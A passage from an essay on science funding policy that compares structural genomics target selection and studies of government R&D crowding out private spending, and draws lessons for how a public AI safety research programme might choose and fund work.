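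*Strategies for Structural Genomics Target Selection* (Gaasterland, 2002) describes a refinement of the rule, a system that grouped proteins into families, identified those with a solved structure, and ranked the rest. A family scored well if its structure looked feasible to determine, its fold was likely to be new, and many models could be built from it. These criteria resemble the three-factor framework, with the number of models as a measure of importance.

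The Initiative was productive by its own measure. Its first phase, from 2000 to 2005, showed that laboratories could determine structures in bulk. In its second phase, it ran four large centres and several smaller ones. *1,000 structures and more from the MCSG* describes the output of one of the large centres, the Midwest Center for Structural Genomics, and mentions the early optimism that such work could cover the whole range of protein sequences.

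*Natively Unstructured Loops Differ from Other Loops* rejects the charge that the centres chose the easiest targets, or "low-hanging fruits", and says that they succeeded where many small studies had failed. It also explains that a high-throughput laboratory has to move on when a structure proves too difficult, and that the centres, like conventional laboratories, avoided membrane proteins. Many medicines act on membrane proteins such as ion channels and G-protein-coupled receptors. So the centres may well have solved hard problems, while the pressure to produce many structures still steered them away from some of the most useful ones.

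A count of structures doesn't show whether biologists needed them. A new fold is of little use to a biologist who doesn't know what the protein does and has no reason to study it. *Quantification of the impact of PSI:Biology* explains that the Initiative sought structures for proteins with unknown folds in its first two phases, then changed course in the third by pairing the centres with biology laboratories that had questions to answer.

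Choosing only protein families with no known structure can also miss targets that would add more coverage. Marsden and colleagues found benefits in choosing extra targets from large families that already had a structure, as well as targets from families without one. Suppose a family with no known structure has 20 members, and one structure would let biologists model all of them. Another family has 1,000 members and one known structure, but its members vary so much that this structure helps biologists model only 300. If a second structure there would help them model 200 more, it would add ten times as many proteins as the first structure in the smaller family.

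An AI safety programme could make the same mistake if it paid for a test of every behaviour that lacks one. It would soon have many tests, mostly for behaviours that are easy to test, and developers might use very few of them. A second test for hidden abilities, an area that already has several teams, could do more good than the first test for something no regulator or company would act on. The programme could reduce this risk by asking each applicant to name someone who would use the result, and by checking with that person before funding the work.

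### Public money and companies' own research

Governments fund research at companies as well as universities. Public money given to companies can displace research spending the companies would have done themselves, just as one donor's money can displace another's.

Wallsten (2000), in *The Effects of Government-Industry R&D Programs on Private R&D*, studied firms involved in the US Small Business Innovation Research programme, which gives grants for commercial research. He found that the grants displaced the firms' own research spending dollar for dollar and had no effect on employment. Firms that win grants tend to do more research, but this could be because firms that already do a lot of research are better at winning grants, so Wallsten estimated the effects in both directions together. Larger firms and firms that did more research won more grants.

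By contrast, *Effects of Government R&D on Private R&D Investment and Productivity*, an older study of the whole US economy, found that each dollar of government contract research in industry led to about 27 cents of additional private research. It found weaker evidence that government-funded research in universities and public laboratories also encouraged private spending. Toole (1999) and his co-authors reviewed 35 years of such studies and called the findings "ambivalent" overall. They also criticised the literature for being unclear about what experiment each study was observing.

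Part of the disagreement probably comes from what the government was buying. In a grant programme, firms propose their own projects and officials pick the best. The Cato Institute's *R&D Boondoggle* argues that officials who choose the most commercially promising proposals will support projects that firms were inclined to pay for anyway. The programme then looks successful because its projects lead to products. Under a contract, by contrast, a firm does research that the government wants and that the firm might never have started otherwise. The firm may add some of its own money in the hope of winning the next contract.

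The studies also measured different things. Suppose a firm wins a $100,000 grant and cuts its own research spending by the same amount, but three other firms learn from its results and each spend $20,000 more on research. A study of grant-winning firms would find no gain in research spending, while a study of the whole economy would find a gain of $60,000, and both would be right. But a national study can also show a gain that public funding didn't cause, because a promising new technology can lead governments and companies to spend more at the same time without either influencing the other.

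A government that wants more AI safety research should be most careful about paying AI companies for work that improves their products. Suppose it gives a company $10 million for research on human feedback, which companies already fund generously. If the grant simply replaces the company's own spending, the company does the same safety research as before and has $10 million to spend on something else, perhaps on making its models more capable. Funding for work on model organisms is less likely to have this problem, because companies have reasons to avoid that work. The government could also ask how much the company spent on the same subject in the previous three years, and pay only for research above that level.

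This problem is less likely with university research, but still possible. If public money pays academics to develop a training method that companies want, the companies may wait for the result instead of developing it themselves. The public then gets an open method in place of a secret one, which may be worth paying for even if the total amount of research doesn't grow.

### How far the comparison goes

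AI safety has at least 1,100 full-time staff, whereas about 16,000 scientists applied to NIH each year in Myers's data. A programme the size of Illuminating the Druggable Genome could therefore change AI safety far more than it changed biology. It would also be harder to evaluate. Myers could detect small differences because he had millions of scientist-call pairs, but an evaluation of an AI safety fund with 60 winners across a dozen areas would detect only a very large effect.

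The price of moving a researcher to a new topic may also be different. Myers notes that single pieces of laboratory equipment in biomedicine routinely cost more than $100,000, and a virologist can't easily use hers for something else. Computers and software are easier to reuse, so a machine-learning researcher might move for less money. But she may also have offers from companies that no public grant can match, while NIH's applicants had few offers on that scale.

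AI also changes faster. The human genome stayed the same over the ten years of Illuminating the Druggable Genome, but a ten-year AI safety programme would have to choose its questions before anyone had built most of the systems it was meant to make safe. The fading of Myers's effect is therefore less of a worry, because four years of attention may cover the time that many AI safety questions stay useful. The pace of change also means that a funder can't wait for a study like his before deciding on the next round.

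NIH could buy or make most of what its scientists lacked, such as chemical probes and mice. But a researcher who needs to look inside an unreleased model needs permission from the company that owns it, which a grant doesn't provide. For some of the most neglected areas, a public funder might achieve more by negotiating access for ten teams than by giving each a larger grant.

Biologists also have a fixed list of genes and agreed criteria for when a structure has been determined. AI safety has no complete list of its problems and no agreed unit of progress, so nobody can say what share of the gaps a programme has filled. A funder can still record who worked on a question before the call for proposals, who works on it three years later without the funder's money, and which outside teams use the results.
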